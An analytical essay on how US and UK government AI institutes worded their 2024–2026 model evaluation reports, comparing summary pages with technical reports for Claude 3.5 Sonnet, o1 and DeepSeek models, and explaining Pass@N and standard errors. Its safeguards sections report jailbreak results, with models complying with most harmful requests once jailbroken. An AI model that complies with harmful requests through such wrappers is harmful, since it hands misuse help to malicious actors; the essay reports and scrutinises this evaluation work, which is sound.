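# How US and UK government AI institutes worded their published model evaluations, 2024 to 2026

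## The institutes and the parts of an evaluation report

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests AI models. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and the British one as the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Since November 2024 they have published results for named models, usually comparing the share of a set of tasks that each model solved. In their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Ten months later the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "The report is clear that American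 AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

The two sentences are about different reports, so they don't contradict each other, and some of the gaps in the DeepSeek tests were much larger. But both rely on the same kind of evidence, and on their own they give very different impressions of how much a test score can prove.

### Who the evaluators are

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By spring 2024, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, and the British and American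 governments had signed a memorandum on testing models together.

US AISI grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda are not legally binding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) contrasted them with a California bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, under which developers could have faced penalties.

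UK AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had a changed mandate but remained inside NIST. Official documents still described the institutes' work with developers as voluntary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI the job of making "voluntary agreements" with developers, and a September 2025 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the two original agreements, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

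The institutes could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet early only because Anthropic voluntarily gave them access for a limited period, and they shared their initial findings with the company before the release. This matters for reading the texts because the evaluators were writing about a partner whose models they planned to keep testing, though it doesn't mean Anthropic had a say in the wording. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, since anyone can download its models.

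### Three layers of publication

A result can reach the public in a technical report, on a summary page, or in an official's statement.

The technical report is the longest part, and the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs to more than forty pages. Its title page names the two institutes and their parent bodies but no individual authors. Staff at the institutes ran the tests, reviewed the results and prepared the text. For each group of tests, they describe the method, then the results, then what they would do better next time. They include details as small as how many seconds a command could run before it timed out, which are useful mainly to people who build or run such tests. The first page of the text has a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether the model is safe or appropriate for release.

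The summary page is much shorter and probably has far more readers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which UK AISI also posted, has no byline. It covers the methods in four bullet points and presents "selected findings", warning that smaller differences may fall within the margins of error but not giving the size of those margins. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), a trade press article published the same day, draws on the summary, citing the UK AISI blog post. UK AISI has since made the web post its usual format, so its summaries and reports are harder to tell apart.

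An official's statement carries the name of a minister or agency head. The summary page on Claude quotes no official. In the DeepSeek press release, Secretary Lutnick's paragraph comes second, before any numbers, and calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The next paragraph has no named speaker and is worded more cautiously: the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". Because the two kinds of text can appear a few lines apart on the same web page, it is easy to quote the Secretary's words as if they were the evaluators'.

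Legislators are among the readers of such pages. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the institute's DeepSeek report would win bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.

### What the tests measure

Many of the cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The task's author hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a computer system, and the contestant tries to break in and find it. Grading is automatic because it only requires checking whether the contestant submitted the right string. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes, for the easiest, and almost 25 hours, for the hardest. UK AISI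 used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, so a model is less likely to have seen their answers in training.

UK AISI also gives its tasks a capability level, meaning the human skill that its expert reviewers think a task demands. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. A model that solves an apprentice-level task may still be unable to do an apprentice's job, and UK AISI does not guarantee that the tasks reflect realistic workflows.

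A language model only produces text, so the evaluators turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that lets it act. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The program runs the command in a sealed-off virtual machine, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. On Cybench, this continued until the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages. The score therefore depends on both the model and the program, and a badly designed program can lower a good model's score.

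The evaluators run existing models, called reference models, through the same tests so they can compare the scores. For the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model can do no more than models already on the market, its release probably adds little to what an attacker can do.

A human baseline serves a similar purpose, but it differs between benchmarks. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology questions, the baseline comes from PhD-level experts. On MLAgentBench, where an agent has to improve a machine-learning program, 100% usually stands for the best score on a public leaderboard. For Cybench, the only baseline is the fastest team's time. US AISI adjusted the biology baseline because the experts could decline to answer and the models, in the main test, could not. It credited each expert with the value of a random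 guess for every skipped question (a quarter of a point if there were four options).

Evaluators test safeguards differently. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusal, for example by wrapping the request in a special template. The evaluators send a model requests it would normally refuse, with and without the jailbreak, and count how often it complies. A high count suggests that the safeguards are weak, but it doesn't establish that the answers would have helped a criminal much, since evaluators sometimes grade only whether the model complied and not whether its answer was correct.

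### Pass@N and the standard error

Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. The new Claude had ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks. It solved eight tasks every time and another five at least once, including Delulu, which it solved twice. All 13 count as solved under Pass@10, which gives 32.5%. Pass@1, the average success rate over single attempts, was 26.5%.

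The gap between the two measures can be much wider than that. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for break-ins, because an attacker can tell when one has succeeded and can keep trying until it does. It would overstate a model's ability on work where nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. The summary page on Claude gives the 32.5% as the share of tasks the model solved, without mentioning the ten attempts.

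Forty tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluators might have chosen, and another forty would have given a somewhat different score by chance. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary from sample to sample. It is the standard deviation of the task scores, which measures how far they spread around their average, divided by the square root of the number of tasks, n.

When every task is scored 1 if solved and 0 if not, the formula for the standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score. A share p of the scores lies at a distance 1 − p from the average, and the remaining share 1 − p lies at a distance p. The average squared distance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

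If a model solves 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/40), about 7.5 percentage points. In their report on OpenAI's o1 a month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 35.0 ± 7.6 for models with this score, slightly more because they divided by n − 1. Roughly two times in three, a score falls within one standard error of the rate the model would reach over a very large number of similar tasks. Here that means a range from about 27% to 43%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

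When two models take the same tasks, a reader needs the task-by-task results to judge the gap between their scores, even if both scores have error bars. Suppose model A solves 20 of 40 tasks and model B solves 16, a gap of 10 percentage points. If they had taken separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 points, so the gap could easily be noise. When they take the same tasks, the standard error depends on which ones each model solved. If A solved everything B solved plus four more, the standard error is under 5 points and A's lead looks fairly solid. If A solved twelve tasks that B failed, and B solved eight that A failed, the scores are the same but the standard error is about 11 points.

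The standard error mainly reflects the choice of tasks. In the o1 report, the evaluators added that their error bars do not reflect how much results might change with a different agent design. A narrow error bar therefore doesn't establish that the test was fair.

CAISI later wrote much of this into draft guidance for other evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends giving standard errors or confidence intervals and qualifying claims so that they stay within a benchmark's intended scope. It seems reasonable to hold the institutes' own texts to the same standard.

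### Results, comparisons and consequences

A sentence about an evaluation can state a measured result, make a comparison, or make a claim about real-world consequences. The DeepSeek press release does all three when discussing safeguards.

In CAISI's evaluation, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique. To check this result, a reader needs to know which requests the evaluators sent, how many they sent, and how they graded the answers.

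The comparison is with American reference models, which responded to 8%. Now the choice of reference models matters, and so does the choice of attack. UK AISI pointed out in the Claude report that an attack tuned against one model tends to do disproportionately well against that model. Two accurate measurements can still make a poor comparison if the attack suited one side better. (With a gap as wide as 94 to 8, sampling error is not the main worry.)

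The claim about consequences is that security shortcomings may pose a risk to national security. Test questions alone cannot establish this, because the risk also depends on who uses the model and for what, what other protections surround it, and whether it gives attackers anything that was not already available. The two institutes acknowledged in 2024 that judging the size and probability of a risk requires "a range of additional factors" that their tests did not cover.

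The unsigned text of the press release uses "may" when it moves from test results to the real world, but Lutnick's statement has no such qualifier. His phrase "trailing far behind" is a comparison that readers can check against the scores, while "dangerous and shortsighted" is a judgement about consequences. He links the two with "It shows why", as if the first had proved the second. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), separates judgement from findings by keeping its overall assessment apart from its test results (CAISI, 2026).

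## November 2024: the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned that both institutes had tested the model. The institutes ran these "pre-deployment" tests before the release but did not publish the results until 19 November, four weeks after it.

The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes published together but tested separately, so nearly every result comes from only one of them. During their limited period of access, staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for problems that were limiting the model's performance, adjusted the prompts and virtual machines, and then ran the full set. UK AISI still had to repair its tool for running Python code after the full run, and it counted by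 hand the cases where the model had found a flag but submitted it in the wrong format.

Only US AISI's biology and Cybench results include o1-preview, though NIST's summary page could give the impression that all three reference models were used in every test. In UK AISI's capability tests and US AISI's test of AI development, "the best reference model" means the better of GPT-4o and the old Sonnet, the June 2024 version that the upgrade replaced. The safeguards results compare the new model only with the old Sonnet.

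The scores are now out of date. The new Sonnet solved about a third of UK AISI's "apprentice" hacking tasks. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a later Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But evaluators still have to describe small differences between similar models, and the 2024 texts are a good example of how two careful institutes did so.

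### The disclaimer, clause by clause

The technical report's four-paragraph disclaimer begins by stating that the institutes do not judge whether the model is safe to release. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 post on five models already in public use, had likewise ended by saying that the work gives no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". The refusal also fits the institutes' powers, since they had no authority to hold the model back. So neither the report's publication nor its poor safeguards results was a judgment on whether Anthropic should have released the model when it did.

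The institutes say they tested "a narrow set of domains", and they describe the findings as "preliminary in nature" and the whole as a "partial assessment" at one point in time. UK AISI, for example, left out three of the nine areas of cyber skill that it lists as relevant to risk: social engineering, malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure.

In the second paragraph, the institutes warn that they tested a pre-release version and that an updated version might give different results. It's hard to tell how much this matters, because the methods section describes the tested model as the one on sale, under the same version name. That section also gives the model's release date as 10 October, while the introduction gives 22 October.

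Then comes the clause about comparison. The institutes present the comparisons "only to aid scientific interpretation and research", and write that these cannot reliably compare capabilities and don't endorse any system. (The last paragraph, about commercial products, is the sort of thing a standards agency attaches to any document that names one.)

On the summary page, NIST says the institutes ran the reference models to gauge the upgrade's "relative capabilities" and its possible real-world effects. The next sentence narrows this slightly to assessing "relative capability improvements". Assessing relative capabilities means comparing models, so the stated purpose is roughly what the disclaimer rules out. The page has no equivalent of the sentences about unreliable comparisons and about safety and release. It keeps the word "preliminary" in its conclusion, just after describing the tests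 as in line with current best practices.

The methods section of the technical report makes the two documents easier to reconcile. In it, US AISI and UK AISI write that they made the comparisons to understand the model's capabilities and potential impacts, given that similar models were already available. They call it inappropriate to use the scores to choose a model for a real-world job. This position is milder than the disclaimer's and easier to defend, because a comparison can be too rough to rank four models but still good enough to show if one is far ahead. The disclaimer's blanket wording may be partly intended to keep the scores out of advertisements, but the technical report still gives two different accounts of what its comparisons can be used for.

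### Why the comparisons were rough

One of the institutes' reasons for caution concerns the agents, since an agent that works well with one model may work less well with another. The evaluators had "particularly optimized" theirs for the new and old Sonnets, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

There is independent evidence that a team could change the gap between the old Sonnet and GPT-4o just by picking a different agent. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the hacking benchmark, tested both models with several agent designs. With web search or a more flexible way of using the command line, the old Sonnet did better than with the standard agent, and GPT-4o did worse.

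The institutes deliberately tuned the agents for the new Sonnet, which makes sense for a safety test because they wanted to know whether it could do much more harm than models already on the market. If the new Sonnet isn't far ahead even in a test that favours it, it probably isn't far ahead. They call this a conservative estimate. The tuning makes a finding of "no large jump" more convincing, but it makes a small lead over an OpenAI model less convincing. The old Sonnet is a fairer comparison because the evaluators tuned the agents for it too. It was also the best reference model in most of the tests, so the small number of tasks is usually a bigger problem for those comparisons than the tuning.

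Another problem is that each model got the same number of attempts and messages whatever its price. If model A costs a third as much to run as model B, a user who can afford ten attempts with B could make thirty with A. When it's obvious whether an attempt has worked, the extra attempts can only help. Equal attempts are easy to administer, but a buyer or an attacker would care about what they get for a given budget.

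The scores may also understate what the models could do. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and they expected users to discover better techniques than they could in a short test. UK AISI noticed that scores rose after it fixed two faults in its agent, which suggests that further fixes might have raised them again. Cybench provides weak evidence against an understatement. Halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the new Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so letting it run for longer probably wouldn't have changed much, though a better agent might have.

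### The summary page against the technical report

The table shows the summary page's scores alongside the detail in the technical report. The new Sonnet's score comes first and the best reference model's second.

| Test | Summary page | Number of tasks | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice level | 36% against 29% | 14 | Same scores, identified as Pass@10 |
| UK AISI cyber, technical non-expert level | Not given | 29 | 90% against 82% |
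| US AISI cyber (Cybench) | 32.5% against 35% | 40 | Gap smaller than measurement error |
| US AISI AI development (MLAgentBench) | 57% against 48% | 9 | No statistically significant improvement |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% against 64% | 6 task families | Same scores, with results for each family |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 47% against 35% | 6 task families | Same scores, with results for each family |
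| UK AISI machine learning | Not given | 2 task families | 5% against 0% |

The summary page covers all of this only with a general note about margins of error, which doesn't identify the differences it applies to.

### Five apprentice tasks out of fourteen

The percentage in the first row is based on a small number of tasks. On the summary page, the sentence about UK AISI's cyber tests mentions a suite of 47 challenges and then gives the share of "apprentice" tasks that the model solved, but omits that only 14 of the 47 were at that level. Of those 14, the new Sonnet solved five and the old Sonnet four. The standard error on a score of five out of 14 is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the two models.

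In the technical report, UK AISI describes two gaps wider than the summary page's seven points as within the margin of error. The first is in finding vulnerabilities, where the new Sonnet scores 36% at apprentice level and the old one 22%. The second is a lead of 72% to 61% in network operations. A month later, in the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI gave 46% as the best reference score at apprentice level, from a group that now included the new Sonnet.

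The page also leaves out the easier tasks, where the new Sonnet solved 90% and the old one 82%, a difference of about two tasks out of 29. It is reasonable to lead with the harder level, since a score of 90% leaves little room to see improvement. But someone who reads only the page learns that the model failed nearly two thirds of the apprentice tasks without learning that it solved nearly all of those a level below. The missing number seems at least as relevant for judging what a person with little security training could get out of the model.

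"Cybersecurity apprentice" is level 2 on a scale that UK AISI made for rating tasks. Level 0 means no security skill, level 1 a technical non-expert, level 2 an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, level 3 a practitioner with three to ten years, and level 4 an expert. Levels 5 and 6 represent moderately and well-resourced nation states, and no task was rated that high. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and a researcher at the institute then adjusted the ratings for consistency. A task can have several ratings. For example, breaking out of a restricted directory is level 2 for exploiting a vulnerability and level 1 for network operations.

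Fifteen of the 47 tasks came from the CSAW competition, which UK AISI had described in May 2024 as aimed at university students. The raters could look at how human competitors had done on those tasks, but relied on expert judgement for the 32 private ones. The label is therefore only an estimate of the skill a puzzle needs. An apprentice at a security company also writes reports, asks colleagues for help and works out which problem to look at first, none of which is in a capture-the-flag task. The summary page puts the label in quotation marks, which is some warning, but calls it a "level of competency" and leaves out UK AISI's caveat that the tasks may not match real workflows.

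The definition of "apprentice level" has also changed since. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes it as less than one year of experience. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* went back to roughly one to three years. By then, 25 of the 70 tasks in the set were apprentice level.

The summary page lists testing with human help among its methods but omits the results, which are some of the best evidence of what the new Sonnet could do with that help. UK AISI took three tasks that the model had failed and had a person give it hints or correct its course. On a web security task at apprentice level, the tester supplied the strategy and part of the code, but the model still couldn't write a working exploit. On a network task, it surveyed the network and made a correct plan but failed to carry it out. On a harder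 task, it consistently found two of three vulnerabilities but got no further with the third, even with hints. Three tasks are a small sample, but they show where the model got stuck much more clearly than the 36% figure does.

### One success in ten attempts on Cybench

The new Sonnet scored 32.5% on US AISI's Cybench test, slightly below the best reference score of 35%. US AISI writes in the technical report that any difference between it and the best reference models was smaller than measurement error.

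The old Sonnet and o1-preview tied for first place with 14 tasks each, one more than the new Sonnet. Both solved the same 13 tasks as the new Sonnet, and each solved its extra task in only one of ten attempts. If those two attempts had failed, all three models would have had the same score. Because the models took the same 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap can be calculated. It is about 2.5 percentage points, the same size as the gap.

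The order also depends on the measure. On Pass@1, the average over single attempts, the new Sonnet comes first with 26.5%, ahead of o1-preview with 25.8%, the old Sonnet with 25.3% and GPT-4o with 19.0%, with standard errors between five and seven points. The summary page would have been equally accurate if it had used Pass@1, and it would have shown the new model first. It uses Pass@10, which US AISI treats as its main result, so there's no sign that anyone chose the measure to favour a particular conclusion.

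None of the four models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. A few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had found that, without step-by-step guidance, none of their agents solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. Their models included the old Sonnet, which solved a 75-minute task once in US AISI's test. US AISI used a different agent, gave it ten attempts and fixed bugs in some of the tasks, and the report doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The old Sonnet's performance on Cybench therefore depends on the test setup as well as the model.

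### Nine machine-learning tasks

US AISI used nine of the original 13 MLAgentBench tasks, leaving out four that came with little or no working code. In one of the nine, the model has to improve a program that identifies marine wildlife in underwater photographs. Each model had five attempts at each task. The starting program's performance counts as 0%. A public leaderboard set the 100% mark where one existed, and US AISI otherwise used the measure's highest possible value.

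The summary page reports "an average score of 57% improvement" for the new Sonnet, compared with 48% for the best reference model. This means that the model covered, on average, 57% of the distance between the starting point and the top of the scale, not that it made the programs 57% better. Depending on the task, the same score can reflect a tiny gain in accuracy or a very large one.

The old Sonnet's reference score is also inconsistent. It is 48% on the summary page and in the technical report's list of findings, but 46.2% in the results table, which matches the average of its nine task scores. GPT-4o's task scores average 34%, but the table gives its total as 22.5%. These look like errors left over from an earlier draft, and correcting the first would increase the new Sonnet's lead.

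US AISI found that even the larger lead, nine points over the old Sonnet, was not statistically significant. The new model had the best average on six of the nine tasks, but on one, making a language model produce text faster, it scored 10% and the old one 47%. Comparing the two models task by task gives a lead of 11 points with a standard error of about eight, so the lead could quite easily come from the choice of tasks. This is probably the clearest case where the page should have repeated the technical report's own sentence, because nine points looks like a real advance and few readers would doubt it after a general remark about "smaller differences".

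UK AISI's results in the same domain rest on even less independent evidence than the number of attempts suggests. It grouped its tasks into families, each containing several versions of one kind of problem, and weighted the families equally. In software engineering, the new Sonnet scored 66% and the old one 64%, but the old model did better in three of the six families. In general reasoning, the new Sonnet scored 47% and GPT-4o 35%. About two thirds of that gap comes from a single family with only four versions, in which the model works out how profitable various activities are. The new Sonnet succeeded on 87% of attempts in that family and GPT-4o on 37%. Without that family, the new Sonnet's lead in general reasoning would be less than five points.

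UK AISI adapted just over half of the families in these UK tests from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and others come from public benchmarks. The summary page's description of the tests as "privately developed" is therefore only partly right. The technical report acknowledges that some tasks are public and that a model may have seen the answers in training. UK AISI also reports there that some technical failures may have been recorded as failures by the model.

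The page omits the machine-learning result, although machine learning is the part of the UK suite closest to AI development. The new Sonnet scored 5%, by occasionally repairing a faulty training run, and both reference models scored zero. Two task families are too few to show much about which model was best, but the scores suggest that none of them could do this work reliably in late 2024. That would have been useful context for the headline figure of 57%.

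### The biology result behind "at times"

According to the summary page, the new Sonnet performed comparably to the reference models in biology and "significantly below measured human expert baselines in most instances". With access to bioinformatic tools, its performance rose, "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines".

"At times" refers to one set of questions, SeqQA. US AISI used five of the eight sets in LAB-Bench and gave the models tools for two of them, SeqQA and CloningScenarios. SeqQA has 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. With a Python interpreter and some standard biology packages, the new Sonnet did "slightly better" than the human experts on this set. CloningScenarios has 33 questions about planning how to combine pieces of DNA. The tools had no clear effect there, and the model scored well below the experts. It also scored below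 them on laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about the same as them on tables.

SeqQA makes up just over half of the questions in the five sets, so the phrase is based on more than a few answers. The comparison with tools is also the fairer one, because the human experts had tools for these two sets as well. The page doesn't convey how well this kind of question suits a computer. A person looking for a pattern in a long DNA sequence uses software, and a model that can write a few lines of Python can do the same. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, describes SeqQA as a collection of "formulaic tasks" that in many cases benefit from specialised tools. It also reports that models have since passed the human level on CloningScenarios, though it repeats an earlier warning about how the human baseline for that set was made.

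Beating experts on SeqQA therefore doesn't show that a model can help with a dangerous experiment. US AISI wrote that once a model reaches expert level on multiple-choice questions, evaluators need other methods, such as studies where people attempt laboratory work with and without the model. It also noted that its tests covered practical research and left out knowledge of "unequivocally risky activities" such as making biological weapons. None of this is on the summary page, and the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found that the biology and safeguards results "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

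All of the published biology results come from the US institute. Both documents include the same notice that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither gives a reason. The domain was important to UK AISI, whose *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists chemical and biological capabilities as one of the institute's two areas of work on misuse.

UK AISI did not always keep such results private. In May 2024 it published scores for five models, identified only by colours, on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and found that most did about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience. In December 2025 it again published biology results without saying which models they came from, and withheld the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". The most likely explanation for withholding the results in November 2024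 is that the report was about a named model that anyone could use, and readers would have learned from a published score which product to try or avoid. That is a guess, though, and the withheld findings could have been worrying, reassuring or too uncertain to publish.

The American result can support only limited conclusions, because "comparable to reference models" describes scores on a public multiple-choice benchmark, and the evaluator had chosen not to ask about the most dangerous knowledge. Anthropic had seen the initial findings, so it presumably knew more about the model's biological capabilities than a reader of the report could.

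### "Routinely circumvented"

The safeguards results are the least ambiguous in the report, because the jailbreaks changed the model's behavior by more than statistical error could explain. When US AISI sent the new Sonnet harmful requests without a jailbreak, an automated grader gave 98% of the responses the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of the four jailbreaks it reported, at least half of the responses scored four or five out of five. UK AISI's most effective jailbreak on plain questions got the model to comply with about 78% of requests from a public test set in a single attempt, and with about 98% in at least one of five attempts. When the model worked as an agent with tools, a jailbreak raised its compliance from 13% to 84%.

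Automated graders scored most of these responses. When US AISI compared its grader with its own staff on 50 examples, the two gave the same score in 32 and were within one point in 47. UK AISI mainly measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so it also applied the same jailbreak to harmless science questions. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%. This makes it less likely that the jailbreak worked only by producing nonsense, but it doesn't directly test the harmful answers.

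On the summary page, UK AISI wrote that the safeguards "can be routinely circumvented". This is a fair description of its most effective jailbreaks but is less accurate for the others. One of those worked on only 19% of requests even after 20 attempts, compared with 53% for the old Sonnet. The technical report states more precisely that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests, which leaves open how well they would work against ordinary users.

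On the page, US AISI goes further than the technical report by writing that the model "provided answers that should have been prevented". In the technical report, both institutes write that their tests "cannot and are not intended to determine which requests models should refuse", because developers and countries set different limits. US AISI used "should" even though the same point about subjectivity appears a few lines earlier on the page.

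The institutes qualify both findings by calling them consistent with prior research on the vulnerability of other AI systems. This is true, since UK AISI found in May 2024 that all four models it tested complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. But the phrase also extends a finding about Anthropic's model to the whole industry, and the institutes hadn't tested any other company's safeguards in this exercise. Their results can't establish whether the new Sonnet was easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, though a reader could easily take "consistent with" to mean "no worse than".

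The page also qualifies the result by noting that developers may have other protections against misuse, and that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". This is accurate too, since a company can, for example, monitor accounts and ban users, which a test of the model's refusals wouldn't detect. Oddly, the page attaches several specific qualifications to a jump from 13% to 84%, but none to a one-task lead on the apprentice challenges.

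The page also doesn't indicate how much work a jailbreak took. In the technical report, US AISI suggested that future tests account for the time and information an attacker needs. By December 2025, UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so "can be circumvented" was still true of all of them. But the expert time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

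## December 2024: the joint report on OpenAI's o1

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. US AISI and UK AISI had tested an early version, and on 18 December they published a technical report and a summary page, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They reused much of November's text, including the warning that the comparisons can't reliably rank models, so their changes are fairly easy to see.

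US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 in three domains, compared with four for Claude. They left out safeguards, which had produced the clearest results for Claude, and neither document explains why. A likely reason is that their version of o1 lacked the "full set of mitigations" planned for the public release, as they write in a new section on limitations in the technical report. Jailbreaking a model without some of its protections would have revealed little about the public version.

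According to the summary page, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) helped with biology. The technical report describes only the cyber experts' work. They read transcripts of o1 and the reference models, and gave opinions on how realistic the Cybench tasks were and how the models might do on real tasks "of concern". The report doesn't include those opinions, so the experts' involvement gives the results some extra authority without giving readers anything more to check.

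### An early version of o1

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. This matters a lot in an agent test because the program around the model can only run commands it can read. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again.

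The institutes wrote that a version of o1 better optimized for tools might score higher, and that their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". In November they had only warned that an updated Claude might give different results. Taken literally, the new sentence means that the evaluation doesn't cover the o1 people were using when the report came out. But the technical report is inconsistent about whether the institutes tested the released version. The methods section calls the tested model "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", while the limitations section refers to the public release in the future tense, although the report was published 13 days after it. The institutes probably wrote the limitations section before the release and never updated it.

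The summary page includes the tool problems and the "no claims" sentence but does not mention the missing mitigations. The tool problems would lower the scores, while the missing mitigations might raise them if a more fully trained model would have refused some of the hacking tasks. Someone who reads just the summary page would assume that the released model could only be more capable than the tested one.

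The tool problems probably explain o1's surprisingly low score on UK AISI's "Bugged Tools" test, in which a model has to complete tasks with external tools and notice when a tool is faulty. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 72% of its attempts and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, in 73%, but o1 succeeded in only 24%. It is unlikely that o1 had become that much worse at the underlying task. UK AISI had also fixed the serious errors in its software agent after trial runs with the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, so faults that only affected o1 may have remained.

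On release day, OpenAI mentioned the government tests in a single sentence of the o1 system card, its safety report on the model. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that the results were "not included in this report". The institutes had shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, but the company may have thought it was up to the governments to publish them. The public did not learn the results until almost two weeks later.

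In the web version of the card, OpenAI (2024) also lists two versions of the model that it used for its own tests, a "near-final" one and the one it released. The improvements between them included better format following, which is close to the problem the institutes had run into. OpenAI doesn't say which version it gave the institutes. It decided that its earlier "frontier testing results" still applied to the released model, whereas the institutes declined to extend theirs to that model. Both positions are reasonable, since OpenAI knew what it had changed and the institutes may not have.

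### "On par with the reference models"

Unlike November's summary page, December's gives an overall verdict, just before the findings: o1 "largely demonstrated performance on par with the reference models tested", except for "additional capabilities noted in cybersecurity challenges related to cryptography". The technical report has no such sentence. The table below gives the main scores behind the verdict, all of which are on the summary page except those in the third row.

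| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI cyber (Cybench) | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| UK AISI cyber, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| US AISI AI development (MLAgentBench) | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The verdict is quite useful to a busy reader because it sums up what the reference models are there to show, which is whether the new model can do much more than those already on the market. It also makes it harder to present one row of the table as the result. The word "largely" leaves some room for exceptions, and a note about margins of error follows immediately.

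But "on par" can mean that a test showed two models to be equal, or that it was too small to tell them apart. Most of these tests were too small to show equality. The phrase also groups together four quite different models. On MLAgentBench, o1 scored 48%, the old Sonnet 30% and GPT-4o 24%, so o1 was on par with the best reference models and well ahead of the others.

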